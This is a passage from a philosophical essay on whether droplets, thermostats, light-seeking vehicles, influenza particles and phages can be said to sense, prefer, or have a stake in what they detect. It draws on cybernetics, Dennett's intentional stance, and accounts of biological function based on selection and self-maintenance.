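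A fairer obstacle would be a fine mesh that lets the acid through but stops the droplet. The droplet would presumably press against the mesh, as the filings press against the card. The mesh would also hold up a bacterium, but if the mesh were small, the bacterium's random tumbles would eventually take it around the edge.

Droplets also pass the tests of displacement and reversal. In *Dynamics of Chemotactic Droplets in Salt Concentration Gradients*, Čejková, Novák and colleagues put a droplet of decanol, an oily alcohol, at one end of a shallow pool 76 millimetres long. It wandered at random until they added salt at the other end, and after a delay it travelled almost straight to the salt. When they added more salt every five minutes at alternate ends, the droplet reversed each time. It also moved towards a source with 50 micromoles of salt rather than one with 10. It did not respond when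 there was too little salt, and with 100 micromoles it made only a brief, jerky movement.

Decanol lowers the surface tension of the water around it, and liquid flows from areas of low surface tension to areas of high surface tension. Ink in the pool showed this flow spreading away from the droplet. Dyed salt then spread towards the droplet along the shortest path, and the droplet followed that path. The uneven surface tension varies with the salt and helps move the droplet, so the droplet passes the detection test in the same unsatisfying way as soft iron.

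The source of energy distinguishes some of these cases. Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, divides self-moving droplets into those with no reactive chemistry, those that carry fuel and those that carry a catalyst and take fuel from their surroundings. He puts the maze solvers in the first group and calls their movement "closest in kind to a ball rolling down a hill". A gradient drives them to the state of lowest energy, where they stop. He contrasts them with a slime mould, which explores many paths through a maze before it reinforces the right one. The comparison with a rolling ball suits the decanol droplet less well, since it wandered before there was any salt gradient.

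A droplet of the second kind is much more like a bacterium. Hanczyc's own droplets carry oleic anhydride, which reacts with water at the surface. The reaction drives flows that keep the droplet moving for minutes or hours. In a gradient of acidity, the reaction runs faster on the more alkaline side, and the droplet moves toward that side. The gradient steers the droplet, but the droplet's fuel supplies most of the power, so a test based on the source of energy no longer excludes it.

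### Whether droplets are models of cognition

Hanczyc argues that the surface of such a droplet acts as a sensor and the flow inside it as a motor, together forming a primitive link between sensing and movement. McGivern (2019), in *Active materials*, considers whether droplets are "minimal models" of cognition. A minimal model explains a behaviour by reproducing it with as few ingredients as possible. In physics, where the idea comes from, a simple grid of particles can explain how fluids flow because it shares the features of real fluids that matter for flow. McGivern argues that a minimal model of cognition would likewise have to share the essential features of cognition, and so would be a very simple case of it. Anyone who denies that droplets are cognitive must then explain what makes them useful as models.

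Brancazio and Meyer reject the choice. They count behaviour as cognitive only if it links sensing to movement in a way that serves the system's needs for continued existence. Bacteria meet this condition when they swim towards food, but the droplet does not, because the acid in the maze does nothing to sustain it. They make the same point about memory. Droplets and slime moulds both avoid trails they left earlier, but a slime mould will cross its trail when it has no fresh ground left to search, and the droplets that Brancazio and Meyer discuss show no such flexibility. They still consider droplets useful as models, because droplets show how simple a mechanism can produce behaviour that researchers might have thought required internal representation.

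This is a stakes argument, and like the stakes condition it would exclude the mutant *E. coli* that swims towards galactose it cannot use. Brancazio and Meyer also quote Bich and Moreno, who give a reason that depends less on need. They argue that the external gradient directly controls a droplet's direction, whereas a bacterium's movement comes from the same processes that keep it alive. The contrast is fair for a maze-solving droplet but weaker for a droplet that burns fuel.

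Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, examined whether fuelled droplets have stakes. He argues that a rock has none because it lasts until something destroys it, and until then it isn't persisting well or badly. A dissipative structure, such as a flame, constantly breaks down and persists only while energy flows through it, so we can measure how well it is persisting. An oil droplet is like the rock. But the reaction on its surface, the flow this causes and the resulting motion together form a dissipative structure, and if anything here preserves itself, it is this process rather than the droplet.

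In Egbert's simulation, the droplet moved towards conditions that sped up its reaction, which then burned out sooner than in a droplet held in place. Judged by how long the reaction lasts, moving made it worse off. When Egbert let the droplet refuel from its surroundings, it moved back and forth between its two resources, towards whichever was in shorter supply at its surface. Moving now gave it more fuel than staying still. When he slowed its uptake of one resource, it settled closer to that resource. So the same mechanism can help or harm the reaction, depending on what the droplet's surroundings contain. Brancazio and Meyer regard any such benefit as accidental, and it's hard to disagree in the case without refuelling.

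### Telling a signal from a push

We can exclude all these droplets without asking whether they benefit from moving. Besides requiring that the gradient not power the response, we can require a link between the part that registers the gradient and the part that acts, one we could cut while both parts kept working. In *E. coli*, this link is CheY, the protein that carries the signal from receptors to motors. If we remove it, the receptors still bind sugar and the motors still turn. A fuelled droplet has no such link, because the surface reaction that responds to acidity also drives the droplet. Egbert's simulated bacterium has no receptors but still meets the requirement, because we could cut the connection between its metabolism and its tumbling.

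The separate link matters because it makes a false signal possible. We can make a bacterium tumble as if sugar levels were falling when they aren't, but to make a droplet move as if the water were more alkaline on one side, we have to change the forces that move it. The link also gives some content to the claim that a system has a preference. If reversing the link would send the system the other way in the same gradient, its direction depends partly on how it is built, and not just on which way it is pushed.

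So the definition can separate detection and preference from ordinary physical causation without appealing to stakes, as long as it describes the mechanism in more detail than it does now. This would exclude the rock, the needle and the droplets, but it wouldn't separate a bacterium from a toy car that steers towards a torch. The car has its own battery, and anyone can swap the wires between its light sensors and its wheels so that it turns away from the torch.

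## The thermostat

Unlike the droplets, a room thermostat has a link between detector and response that we could cut while both ends kept working. In older thermostats, the detector is two thin strips of different metals welded together. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the double strip bends, and at a certain curvature it opens a switch. A wire connects the switch to a heater. The device does not store the temperature as a number.

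The thermostat, the heater and the room form a feedback loop. The heater warms the room, the warmth bends the strip, and the strip switches off the heater. This feedback is negative because it shrinks any gap between the temperature and the set point, the value to which a regulator returns a quantity. Reversing the switch would turn the heater on in a warm room and off in a cold one. The feedback would then be positive, and any gap would grow.

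### One heating cycle

Suppose the dial is at 20 °C and the outside air is at 0 °C. The switch closes when the room cools to 19.5 degrees and opens when it warms to 20.5. Without a gap like this, it would keep flicking on and off. Suppose the room loses 2 degrees an hour and the heater, when on, adds 6. The room then takes 15 minutes to warm by one degree and 30 minutes to cool again, so the cycle lasts 45 minutes and the heater runs for a third of it.

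Overnight the outside air falls to −10 °C. The room loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference between inside and outside, so it now loses 3 degrees an hour. Warming and cooling each take 20 minutes, so the heater runs half the time. The room still averages about 20 degrees, but the heater uses 50% more fuel than before.

Someone who recorded only the indoor and outdoor temperatures would conclude that the weather has no effect on the room. *The Road to Wanting* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online essay that accompanies a book on the risks of AI, describes an imaginary biologist who studies heated houses and makes this mistake. Cells contain many similar regulators, which is one reason biochemistry is hard to work out from statistics. An observer has to interfere with the feedback loop to see what it does.

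### The three tests

The thermostat passes the test for detection. The strip's curvature varies with the temperature and controls the switch, and the energy for the response comes from the heater's fuel. If we bend the strip with a finger, the heater turns on or off even though the room's temperature hasn't changed.

The thermostat also passes the test for preference. If someone opens a window, lets the room cool to 16 degrees and then shuts the window, the heater runs for a little over an hour, until the room is back at 20.5. If a crowd of guests overheats the room, the heater stays off until the room cools.

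This is a minimal kind of preference. Unlike a shivering mammal, the thermostat corrects the room's temperature rather than its own, and it has only one way to do so. *The Road to Wanting* describes a thermostat whose thermometer has stuck at 67 °F (about 19 °C). The heater keeps running, and the thermostat never switches to another method.

The stuck thermometer is also a crude version of scrambling, so it can serve as the test for stakes. In the worked example, with the outside air at 0 °C, a thermometer stuck at 19 would take the room to about 36 degrees in five hours. The people in it would suffer and their fuel bill would rise, but the thermostat would work as well at 36 degrees as at 20. It would also be unharmed if the thermometer stuck at a high reading and the room froze. A stuck thermometer might make the thermostat last longer, because with a working one the switch closes 32 times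 a day and each closing wears the contacts. The ordinary thermostat therefore fails the third test, and whether it senses depends on whether the stakes condition belongs in the definition.

### Purpose as feedback

One influential account of purpose has no such condition. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable scientific term by defining it through feedback. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted the paths of enemy aircraft. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

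They first divide behaviour into active and passive. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy for what it does, and in passive behaviour the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or, less obviously, a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object adjusts what it does according to how far it still is from the goal. A clock is not purposeful, though someone made it for a purpose, because it doesn't work towards a final condition. They call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

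The essay never mentions thermostats, but a thermostat with its heater fits the definition. It would rank with the amoeba, which follows a source without predicting where the source will go, and below the cat, which runs to where the mouse will be.

The phrase "may be interpreted" makes purpose depend on an interpreter, which is in tension with "intrinsically". Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the first phrase is vague, but reply that purpose is a physiological fact in voluntary action, because a person who lifts a glass of water selects the purpose and the muscles follow. That is a good reason to believe that humans have purposes, but it doesn't show whether torpedoes do. Their method can't show this either, because it deliberately considers only an object's inputs and outputs.

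The torpedo also shows that something can have a purpose, in this sense, without having a stake in achieving it. A torpedo blows up when it reaches its goal. If we scrambled its target-seeking mechanism, it would probably last a little longer because it would miss.

### Whether a thermostat believes anything

The computer scientist John McCarthy went further and credited thermostats with beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle, who recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy answered that it had three beliefs: that it was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right.

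Searle thought this absurd, but McCarthy's position was more modest than the joke suggests. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) holds that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us predict or repair the machine. McCarthy thought beliefs were easiest to ascribe to machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but most useful to ascribe to things whose workings we hardly know.

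The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers*, bases a theory of belief on this kind of usefulness. We often predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. For Dennett, a believer is just a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. He notes that even a lectern might qualify, if we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He rules it out because we already knew that it would stay put.

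The thermostat is Dennett's limiting case. He thinks it is too generous to grant it even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until it makes sense to say that its states are about heat and about this room. He finds "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

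*Agents and Devices* (2018) explains why the simple thermostat is a borderline case. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature near the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that attributing wants to something is justified when it groups together behaviours that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected. By that standard, attributing wants to the thermostat adds very little, because a short description of its strip and switch already covers everything it does.

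Dennett's argument is persuasive about belief, but stakes play no part in it. His improved thermostat could watch the occupants, check the draught seals and order fuel, and still be no worse off if the house froze.

### Agents that only regulate

In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth take an even broader view. They count anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including the wind and a lamp, and describe a thermostat as an agent that "senses the world" and turns a heater on or off. They use the word "senses" as engineers do, for taking in information that affects what a device does, and are not defending a theory of sensing. They also say that whether to treat something as having preferences is a modelling choice.

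*The Road to Wanting* says the thermostat has only something "wantlike", because it steers the room into a narrow range but can't predict, plan or learn. The essay compares it with the digger wasp, which drags a cricket to her burrow and inspects the burrow before bringing the cricket inside. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away each time, and one wasp repeated the whole routine forty times. Wasps from another colony caught on after two or three. This difference in learning hardly matters for sensing, since the wasp that never caught on still found her cricket each time.

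Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, excludes the thermostat for a different reason. He holds that an agent must appraise the significance of what it detects. It must bring to each reading something it has kept from elsewhere, such as a memory or an expectation of consequences, and weigh how much the situation matters. The thermostat keeps a set point, which Ferreira treats as a minimal mandate from its user, but it only compares the temperature with that set point. It detects the effects of its own switching, but no outcome changes how it behaves next time. He therefore classes it as a delegated system, below the threshold for agency.

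Appraisal can't replace stakes, however. We could build a thermostat that remembers the household's habits, weighs the price of fuel against the forecast and decides how warm the house needs to be. It might well meet Ferreira's requirement, but the consequences it weighed would all be for the household, not the thermostat.

### Three meanings of "its goal"

Much of this disagreement arises because "its goal" can mean three things. An ascribed goal is one that observers use to describe or predict what a system does. An installed goal is one that a maker or user put into the system. A system's own goal is one that makes the system itself better off if it is met and worse off if it is not.

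In a normal thermostat the ascribed and installed goals match, so they are easy to confuse. But suppose a fitter puts the dial on crooked, and a thermostat set to 20 degrees holds the room at 17. A visitor who never looks at the dial will say its goal is 17 degrees. The owner will say its goal is 20 and that it needs repair. Neither temperature is better for the thermostat, so it has no goal of its own.

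The test for preference picks out 17 degrees, because the room returns to that temperature after a disturbance. We have to look at the dial or ask the owner to learn about the 20. Only scrambling can reveal a goal that belongs to the system itself.

Dennett would deny that an ascribed goal exists only in the observer's mind. He says that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it predicts successfully is an objective fact. This is fair, and the thermostat's pattern of behavior around 17 degrees is real, but a real pattern in what a thing does need not be a standard by which it does well or badly.

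An installed goal also differs from the maker's reasons for installing it. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue wanted fame and promotion, as *The Road to Wanting* points out, but Deep Blue only searched for good chess moves. Poole and Mackworth describe the thermostat's embedded preference as keeping the occupants comfortable, but the strip responds only to its own temperature. A lamp placed under it would keep the heater off even if the occupants were cold. Programmers who write an objective for a learning agent also install a goal.

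### A thermostat that can destroy itself

We can give the thermostat something to lose. Suppose its circuits fail permanently below 5 °C and the outside air is at −10 °C. With a live temperature reading and the dial at 20 °C, it keeps the room warm and keeps working all winter. If we replace the live reading with one recorded on a mild afternoon, when the temperature stayed above 20 °C, the heater never comes on. After about seven hours, the room cools to 5 °C and the thermostat fails permanently.

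This device passes all three tests, although its detector and switch are the same as before. The only change is a flaw in the circuits, which under the definition turns a thermostat that doesn't sense into one that does. The case is realistic, because many computers run a program that controls a fan, and the fan cools the processor that runs the program.

Viability is a standard that applies to a thermostat whatever its job. The heating loop needs working circuits, and it also keeps those circuits working. This replies to the possible objection that "failure" is still our standard, since a thermostat is broken only relative to the job we gave it.

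A better objection is that the thermostat's goal and its stake are connected only by luck. If the owner turns the dial down to 3 degrees, the same thermostat will let the room cool below 5 and destroy itself while working exactly as designed. A scrambled thermostat that happened to replay a very cold reading would keep the heater on and survive. Nothing inside the thermostat keeps its goal at or above the 5 degrees it needs to survive. In Egbert's simulated bacterium, by contrast, the same metabolism both steers the cell and keeps it going.

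The thermostat also does much less to keep itself in existence than a bacterium does. Like Egbert's rock, it can last without constantly rebuilding itself. Requiring continuous self-maintenance would exclude the thermostat, but it would also make the condition much more demanding than "something at stake". As the definition stands, the fragile thermostat senses temperature, at least while its dial is at a safe setting. Some designers build in this kind of vulnerability on purpose. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), for example, describes an agent that moves towards "its own oblivion" if it misjudges its needs.

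### A vehicle that seeks light

Perhaps a thermostat seems not to sense only because it doesn't move. We can check this with an imaginary vehicle from *Vehicles*, a 1984 book of thought experiments by the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg. The vehicle has two light sensors at the front and two motor-driven wheels at the back, and each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. When a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and run at 10 and 12 centimetres a second, the vehicle turns about 11 degrees every second.

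This vehicle passes the test for detection because a small voltage on the left sensor's wire makes it turn left in the dark. It also passes the test for preference because it heads for the lamp again after someone moves the vehicle or the lamp.

A vehicle with a preference may never reach what it prefers. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots, turns back too sharply, and swings wider and wider until it misses the light. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, who spill a glass of water because the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth. Someone testing for preference would therefore have to look at how the vehicle corrects its course as well as where it ends up.

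The vehicle moves as freely as a bacterium, but it gains nothing by reaching the lamp. Its motors work harder in bright light, which only drains its battery sooner. Scrambling its sensors would leave it no worse off, so it fails the test for stakes, as the ordinary thermostat does. Adding movement to a thermostat would therefore not be enough to give it stakes.

Braitenberg used names such as fear, aggression and love for his vehicles' behaviour to make readers notice how readily they attribute such things to a few wires. If a child connected the wires at random and the vehicle happened to seek light, observers would describe it the same way, even though nobody had given it that goal.

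### Whether the stakes condition begs the question

A critic can object that the stakes condition merely restates the intuition that thermostats don't count. Many writers start from that intuition. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to what most people would say about a thermostat, then says it "merely reacts". *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets thermostats aside, calling them agents only in a broad and metaphorical sense. If someone added stakes to the definition just to exclude thermostats, the fact that it excludes them can't be evidence for the condition.

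One reply comes from *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper on consciousness, which argues that we can swap a thermostat for an equivalent unit and lose nothing that matters to the control of the room, because the old unit had no history of consequences of its own. But we could also swap a bacterium for an identical neighbour and lose nothing that matters to the colony. To say that the first bacterium has lost something, we must already believe that things can go well or badly for it, which is the point in dispute.

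The better reply is that the stakes condition has consequences nobody would have chosen just to fit an intuition. It counts a thermostat with fragile circuits as sensing, which hardly anyone would do, and excludes the mutant *E. coli* in a gradient of galactose, which almost any biologist would include. A rule that merely restated our intuitions about thermostats would treat sturdy and fragile ones alike. The stakes condition separates them by how long each keeps working when its readings are wrong, which we can measure.

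This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that we should use the word "sensing" to mark the distinction. Poole and Mackworth could accept every result here and still say that a thermostat senses the world. Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that the fragile thermostat senses, because adding a clause only to exclude it would be the kind of patch the critic suspected.

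## The virus

A virus is a set of genes in a protein coat, sometimes with a fatty membrane around it. The particle takes in no food and makes nothing while it is outside a cell. Once it infects a cell, its genes redirect the cell's machinery to make more viruses. The particle and the infecting virus need separate tests because the infecting virus has a working detector and the particle may not.

### The particle outside a cell

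An influenza particle is often a sphere about 120 nanometres across, roughly a seventeenth of the length of *E. coli*. It has no flagella, and collisions with water molecules move it around. At body temperature, a free particle of this size typically ends up five or six micrometres from its starting point after one second. Nothing inside the particle affects where it goes, so a freely diffusing virus fails the tests for detection and preference.

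The virus's movement changes when it touches a cell. About 300 spikes of a protein called haemagglutinin cover the particle, and they bind to sialic acid, a sugar at the tips of many molecules on the cell's surface. Each bond is weak, with a half-life of between 0.8 and 5.5 seconds according to *Influenza A virus hemagglutinin and neuraminidase act as novel motile machinery* (Sakai, Nishimura and colleagues, 2017). But the particle comes loose only when all its bonds are open at once. If it had ten bonds and each was open half the time, independently of the others, all ten would be open only about a thousandth of the time.

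The bonds also stop the particle from sliding. Bhatia, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Influenza A Virus as a Multivalent Active Particle*, estimate the diffusion coefficient of a bound particle as roughly

*kλ*²/*n*^α,

where *k* is the rate at which a bond breaks, *λ* is about the length of a bond, *n* is the number of bonds, and α is between 1 and 2. With ten bonds, a particle could take hours to move its own width.

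A second spike protein, the enzyme neuraminidase, frees the virus by cutting sialic acid off the surface, which leaves haemagglutinin less to bind to. Sakai and colleagues coated glass with fetuin, a protein that carries sialic acid, and tracked fluorescent influenza A particles on it. The particles mostly crawled or stayed still, but occasionally one glided at least 0.2 micrometres in under a second. Zanamivir, a drug that blocks neuraminidase, stopped both kinds of movement. Most particles soon fell off when fetuin made up less than 2 per cent of the coating, and more of them stuck in place when it made up over 50 per cent. Between those levels, they moved at random.

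Ziebert and Kulić (2020), in *How Influenza's Spike Motor Works*, explain how binding and cutting could make a particle roll. Suppose it happens to tip slightly to the right. Neuraminidase has had longer to work on the receptors under its left side, so fewer bonds remain there. The stretched bonds on the right pull harder than those on the left, and the particle rolls further right, onto fresh receptors. In their model, cutting produces a driving torque of *p*/*ω*, where *p* is the power the cutting supplies and *ω* is the speed of rotation. Friction produces an opposing torque of *ξω*. The two balance when

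*ω* = ±√(*p*/*ξ*).

With realistic values, this comes to about 0.4 radians per second, within the range that experiments on influenza C suggest. The plus-or-minus sign means that the particle can roll equally well in either direction. On a uniform surface, chance determines the direction, and in the simulations the particle occasionally reverses.

### Straight paths and receptor gradients

Some influenza particles do keep moving in one direction. *Unique Directional Motility of Influenza C Virus Controlled by Its Filamentous Morphology* (Sakai, Takagi and colleagues, 2018) reports that long, thin influenza C particles moved almost straight for minutes at a time. The average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time for a random walk and to the square of time for straight movement. It grew with time to the power 1.7 for these filaments and 1.25 for a spherical strain. The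 paper compares the trail of cut receptors to a memory that one activity of the spike protein writes and another reads.

The trail records where the particle has been and affects where it goes next, but this doesn't show that the particle has a preference. A flame on a fuse also leaves a trail that affects where it goes, because it can't go back over the burnt part, and we wouldn't say that the flame prefers the far end.

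Vahey and Fletcher found a different reason for straight paths in influenza A in *Influenza A virus surface proteins are organized to help penetrate host mucus* (2019). They labelled both spike proteins and measured more than 20,000 filaments. In about a third, one end had at least five times as much neuraminidase as the other. On a coated surface, filaments stepped away from the neuraminidase-rich end about twice as often as towards it, and this persistence raised their diffusion coefficient about fivefold. When Vahey and Fletcher deleted the short tail of the neuraminidase protein, the enzyme drifted around the particle's membrane and the filaments no longer had a favoured direction.

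That direction is relative to the filament's own body. If someone turned a filament round, it would presumably set off the opposite way, and nothing would bring it back to its old heading. A test for preference needs a gradient in the surroundings.

Hamming, Overeem and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Receptor Density-Dependent Motility of Influenza Virus Particles on Surface Gradients*. They used an electric field to spread charged lipids unevenly through a warm membrane, then cooled it to fix them in place and attached receptors to them. Receptor density rose about tenfold over 100 micrometres. They expected particles to drift towards the denser side, where a spike that lets go is more likely to find a new receptor, but the particles didn't. Over a whole track, the average change in receptor density was 0.0012 picomoles per square centimetre, with a margin of error of 0.0034.

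The gradient may have been too shallow, as Hamming and colleagues suggest, since the density differed by only 0.23 per cent across the width of a particle. Unlike *E. coli*, an influenza particle has no known way of storing an earlier reading, so it would have to rely on the difference across its own width.

Particles moved more slowly and held on longer where receptors were dense than where they were sparse. Hamming and colleagues call this an effective way of finding dense patches, which may be good places to enter a cell. That may well be right, but particles could collect in dense patches without sensing them, just as balls rolling at random on a lawn would collect in a muddy patch.

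Even a clear drift on a steeper gradient would probably be biased diffusion, not a preference. The bonds that detect the receptors also hold and pull the particle, so there is no link between a detector and a motor that could be cut. The particle resembles the droplets that carry a catalyst and take fuel from their surroundings. Ziebert and Kulić apply their model to silica beads that nobody would credit with a preferred destination. The beads are coated with DNA and roll over an RNA-coated surface when an enzyme cuts the strands that join bead and surface.

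The particle may still gain from moving. Airway mucus is full of sialic acid, and a particle that sticks there gets swept towards the throat. Sakai and colleagues found that zanamivir cut infection of cultured cells to about a quarter. But a mutant virus they made that moved more slowly than normal infected cells about as poorly as one that didn't move at all, so weak neuraminidase may hinder infection in some way other than by slowing the virus. The evidence from mucus is also mixed. Bhatia and colleagues report that blocking neuraminidase slowed swine influenza in pig mucus but made little difference to influenza A in human mucus, where pore size mattered more. In *Penetration of avian and human influenza A viruses through mucus gel networks*, an H5N1 bird flu virus had more neuraminidase activity than a human strain but got through mucus no better.

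### Phage lambda's two outcomes

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Phage lambda attaches to *E. coli* and injects its DNA, which leads to either lysis or lysogeny. In lysis, the cell makes many new phages and bursts. In lysogeny, the phage's DNA joins the cell's chromosome and lies dormant, and the cell copies it each time it divides. Biologists call this a decision between lysis and lysogeny, in a sense that doesn't require deliberation.

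According to *Stochastic Cell Fate and Longevity of Offspring*, the outcome depends on how many phages have infected the cell and on the cell's size, stress, temperature and starvation. Lysis is more likely in a large cell. Dormancy is more likely when several phages share a cell, which makes sense for the phage because sharing is a sign that phages are plentiful and uninfected cells are becoming scarce.

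According to *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity*, the outcome depends on a phage protein called CII. A high level leads to dormancy and a low level to lysis. It isn't obvious why the number of phages would affect this, because three phages bring three copies of every gene and so should triple the proteins that favour lysis as well as those that favour dormancy. Harju, Guessous and colleagues (2026) show in *Counting to two* that a link to the host's machinery can make the number matter. For example, the host has enzymes that destroy proteins, but only at a limited rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can destroy 100 molecules of CII a minute and each phage's genes make 80. With one phage, no CII builds up, but three phages make 240 molecules a minute, so 140 are left over.

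In *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010) watched infections in individual cells. They made the phages' coats glow to count how many infected each cell, and added a gene that made a cell glow red when it was heading for dormancy. In one recording, which *Single-Cell Studies of Phage λ* reproduces, two cells infected by one phage each made new phages and burst. A third cell, infected by three phages, turned red and kept growing and dividing.

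Zeng and colleagues concluded that each phage in a cell commits separately, and that the cell becomes dormant only if all of them commit to dormancy. On its own, this rule would make dormancy rarer in cells with more phages. If each phage had a 30 per cent chance of committing to dormancy, three would all do so less than 3 per cent of the time. For a cell with three phages to go dormant more often than a cell with one, each phage's chance has to rise above 67 per cent, so the presence of other phages must make each one more likely to commit to dormancy.

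Lambda passes the test for detection. Some mutant *E. coli* are poor at destroying CII, and in these cells lambda goes dormant much more often, even when the number of phages is the same. So the level of CII, which normally varies with the number of phages, helps determine whether lambda goes dormant.

### A peptide left by earlier infections

Lambda responds to the phages in its own cell. Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions*, found that some phages respond to earlier infections in other cells. They infected the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, removed the cells and phages, and grew fresh bacteria in the remaining liquid. When they infected these bacteria with the same kind of phage, more of the infections ended in dormancy. Infected cells release a peptide, a chain of six amino acids, that causes this effect.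 Different phages have different versions of the peptide.

They named the system arbitrium, the Latin for "decision", and traced it to three phage genes. The first, *aimP*, encodes the peptide. The second encodes a receptor, AimR, which at first binds to the phage's DNA and switches on the third gene, *aimX*. The product of *aimX* prevents dormancy, so early infections usually end in lysis. As infections increase, the peptide accumulates outside the cells, and some enters newly infected ones, where it binds to AimR. AimR then detaches from the DNA, *aimX* switches off, and dormancy becomes more likely. *The arbitrium system controls prophage induction* reports that the system also affects when dormant phages reactivate.

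Arbitrium has the separate link that the droplets and the influenza particle lack. If an experimenter adds synthetic peptide to an uninfected culture, the first phages to arrive will go dormant more often, as if many infections had come before. The peptide supplies none of the energy for dormancy or lysis. A phage without a working *aimR* gene could still infect cells, but the peptide would no longer affect whether it goes dormant.

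We can reasonably credit the phage with the detector, although the phage can use it only inside a working cell. The genes for the whole system come from the phage, and the response often destroys the cell. One could object that the infected cell does the detecting, because its ribosomes build AimR with the cell's own energy and materials. Abedon (2017), in a commentary on the discovery, also writes of communication between phage-infected bacteria.

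Preference is harder to establish. The phage doesn't move towards more peptide or less, and going dormant doesn't return the peptide to a set level the way shivering returns a body to its normal temperature. On a strict reading, the phage detects the gradient but prefers neither side of it.

On a more generous reading, the phage is like someone who opens an umbrella when it rains, which keeps them drier without changing the weather. The phage switches to whichever state gives its genes better prospects. If we raise the peptide level, more infections end in dormancy, and if we lower it, more end in lysis. Lysis is irreversible, so we would have to run this test over several infections and attribute the preference to a line of phages. This reading also relies on "better prospects", which is a matter of stakes, so preference and stakes are no longer independent conditions.

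### Stakes from a history of selection

We can estimate how much a phage would lose by misreading the peptide. Suppose lysis releases 100 phages, while a dormant phage's host divides three times in the same period and leaves eight infected cells. Early in an outbreak, half the released phages find a new host, so lysis leads to 50 infected cells. Late in the outbreak, only one in a hundred does, so lysis leads to one. A phage that responds to the peptide can lyse its host early and stay dormant late, which leads to 50 infected cells in the first case and eight in the second. If we scrambled its receptor by swapping its early and late readings, it would stay dormant early and lyse its host late, which leads to eight and one.

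These figures are invented, but models of evolution support the general idea. *Repeated outbreaks drive the evolution of bacteriophage communication* found that selection can favour a system like arbitrium when phages go through one outbreak after another, because hosts are regularly plentiful and then scarce.

According to the selection account, stakes come from this kind of history. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the account as a theory of biological function. On their view, a trait's function is whatever earlier versions of it did that helped their bearers reproduce. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping, because pumping kept our ancestors alive long enough to have children. On this account, a damaged heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, because pumping is still its function. Likewise, arbitrium is supposed to match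 dormancy to a shortage of hosts, so a phage that goes dormant when hosts are plentiful has made a mistake.

The account also gives stakes to the galactose mutant and to the turtle hatchling on the lit beach, because their detectors helped their ancestors.

Systems with no history are a problem for the selection account. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact copy of him. Suppose a chance reaction assembled an exact copy of an arbitrium phage instead. It would infect bacteria and respond to the peptide like any other phage, and scrambling its receptor would reduce its number of descendants just as much. But it has no ancestors, so selection did not shape its receptor. The account therefore implies that the receptor has no function and that the phage has no stake in what the receptor registers.

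Defenders can accept this result. They reply that the term "function" is for explaining why real organisms have the parts they have, and chance copies have no such explanation. If an unusual receptor had no history, we also couldn't say whether it was broken or just different. On this view, a virus made in a laboratory can still have functions. In 2002, Eckard Wimmer's group made infectious poliovirus from chemically assembled DNA. They copied its sequence from a natural strain, so a selection theorist can say that the virus got its functions from that strain.

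This defence works well for a theory of function but less well for a theory of stakes. If Davidson's double cut himself, he would bleed and might die, and this would be bad for him whatever his origins. We can learn what a part is for from its history, but something can apparently go badly for a system that has no history.

### Stakes from self-maintenance

A second account bases stakes on what a system must do to keep existing. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a living thing's existence is always at risk because it has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo, of the enactive school, added adaptivity, the requirement that the organism also regulate those exchanges in ways that help it last. A bacterium meets both requirements.

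Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An organizational account of biological functions*, turn this idea into a definition of function. A part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps blood to the tissues that keep the body alive, including the heart itself. They call this mutual dependence "closure", and also require the system to have differentiated parts, which is a reason to leave out a candle flame. The system's present organisation sets the standard for success, since if the heart stops pumping, the conditions for having a heart soon disappear. The lightning-made double would therefore have functions and stakes from his first heartbeat.

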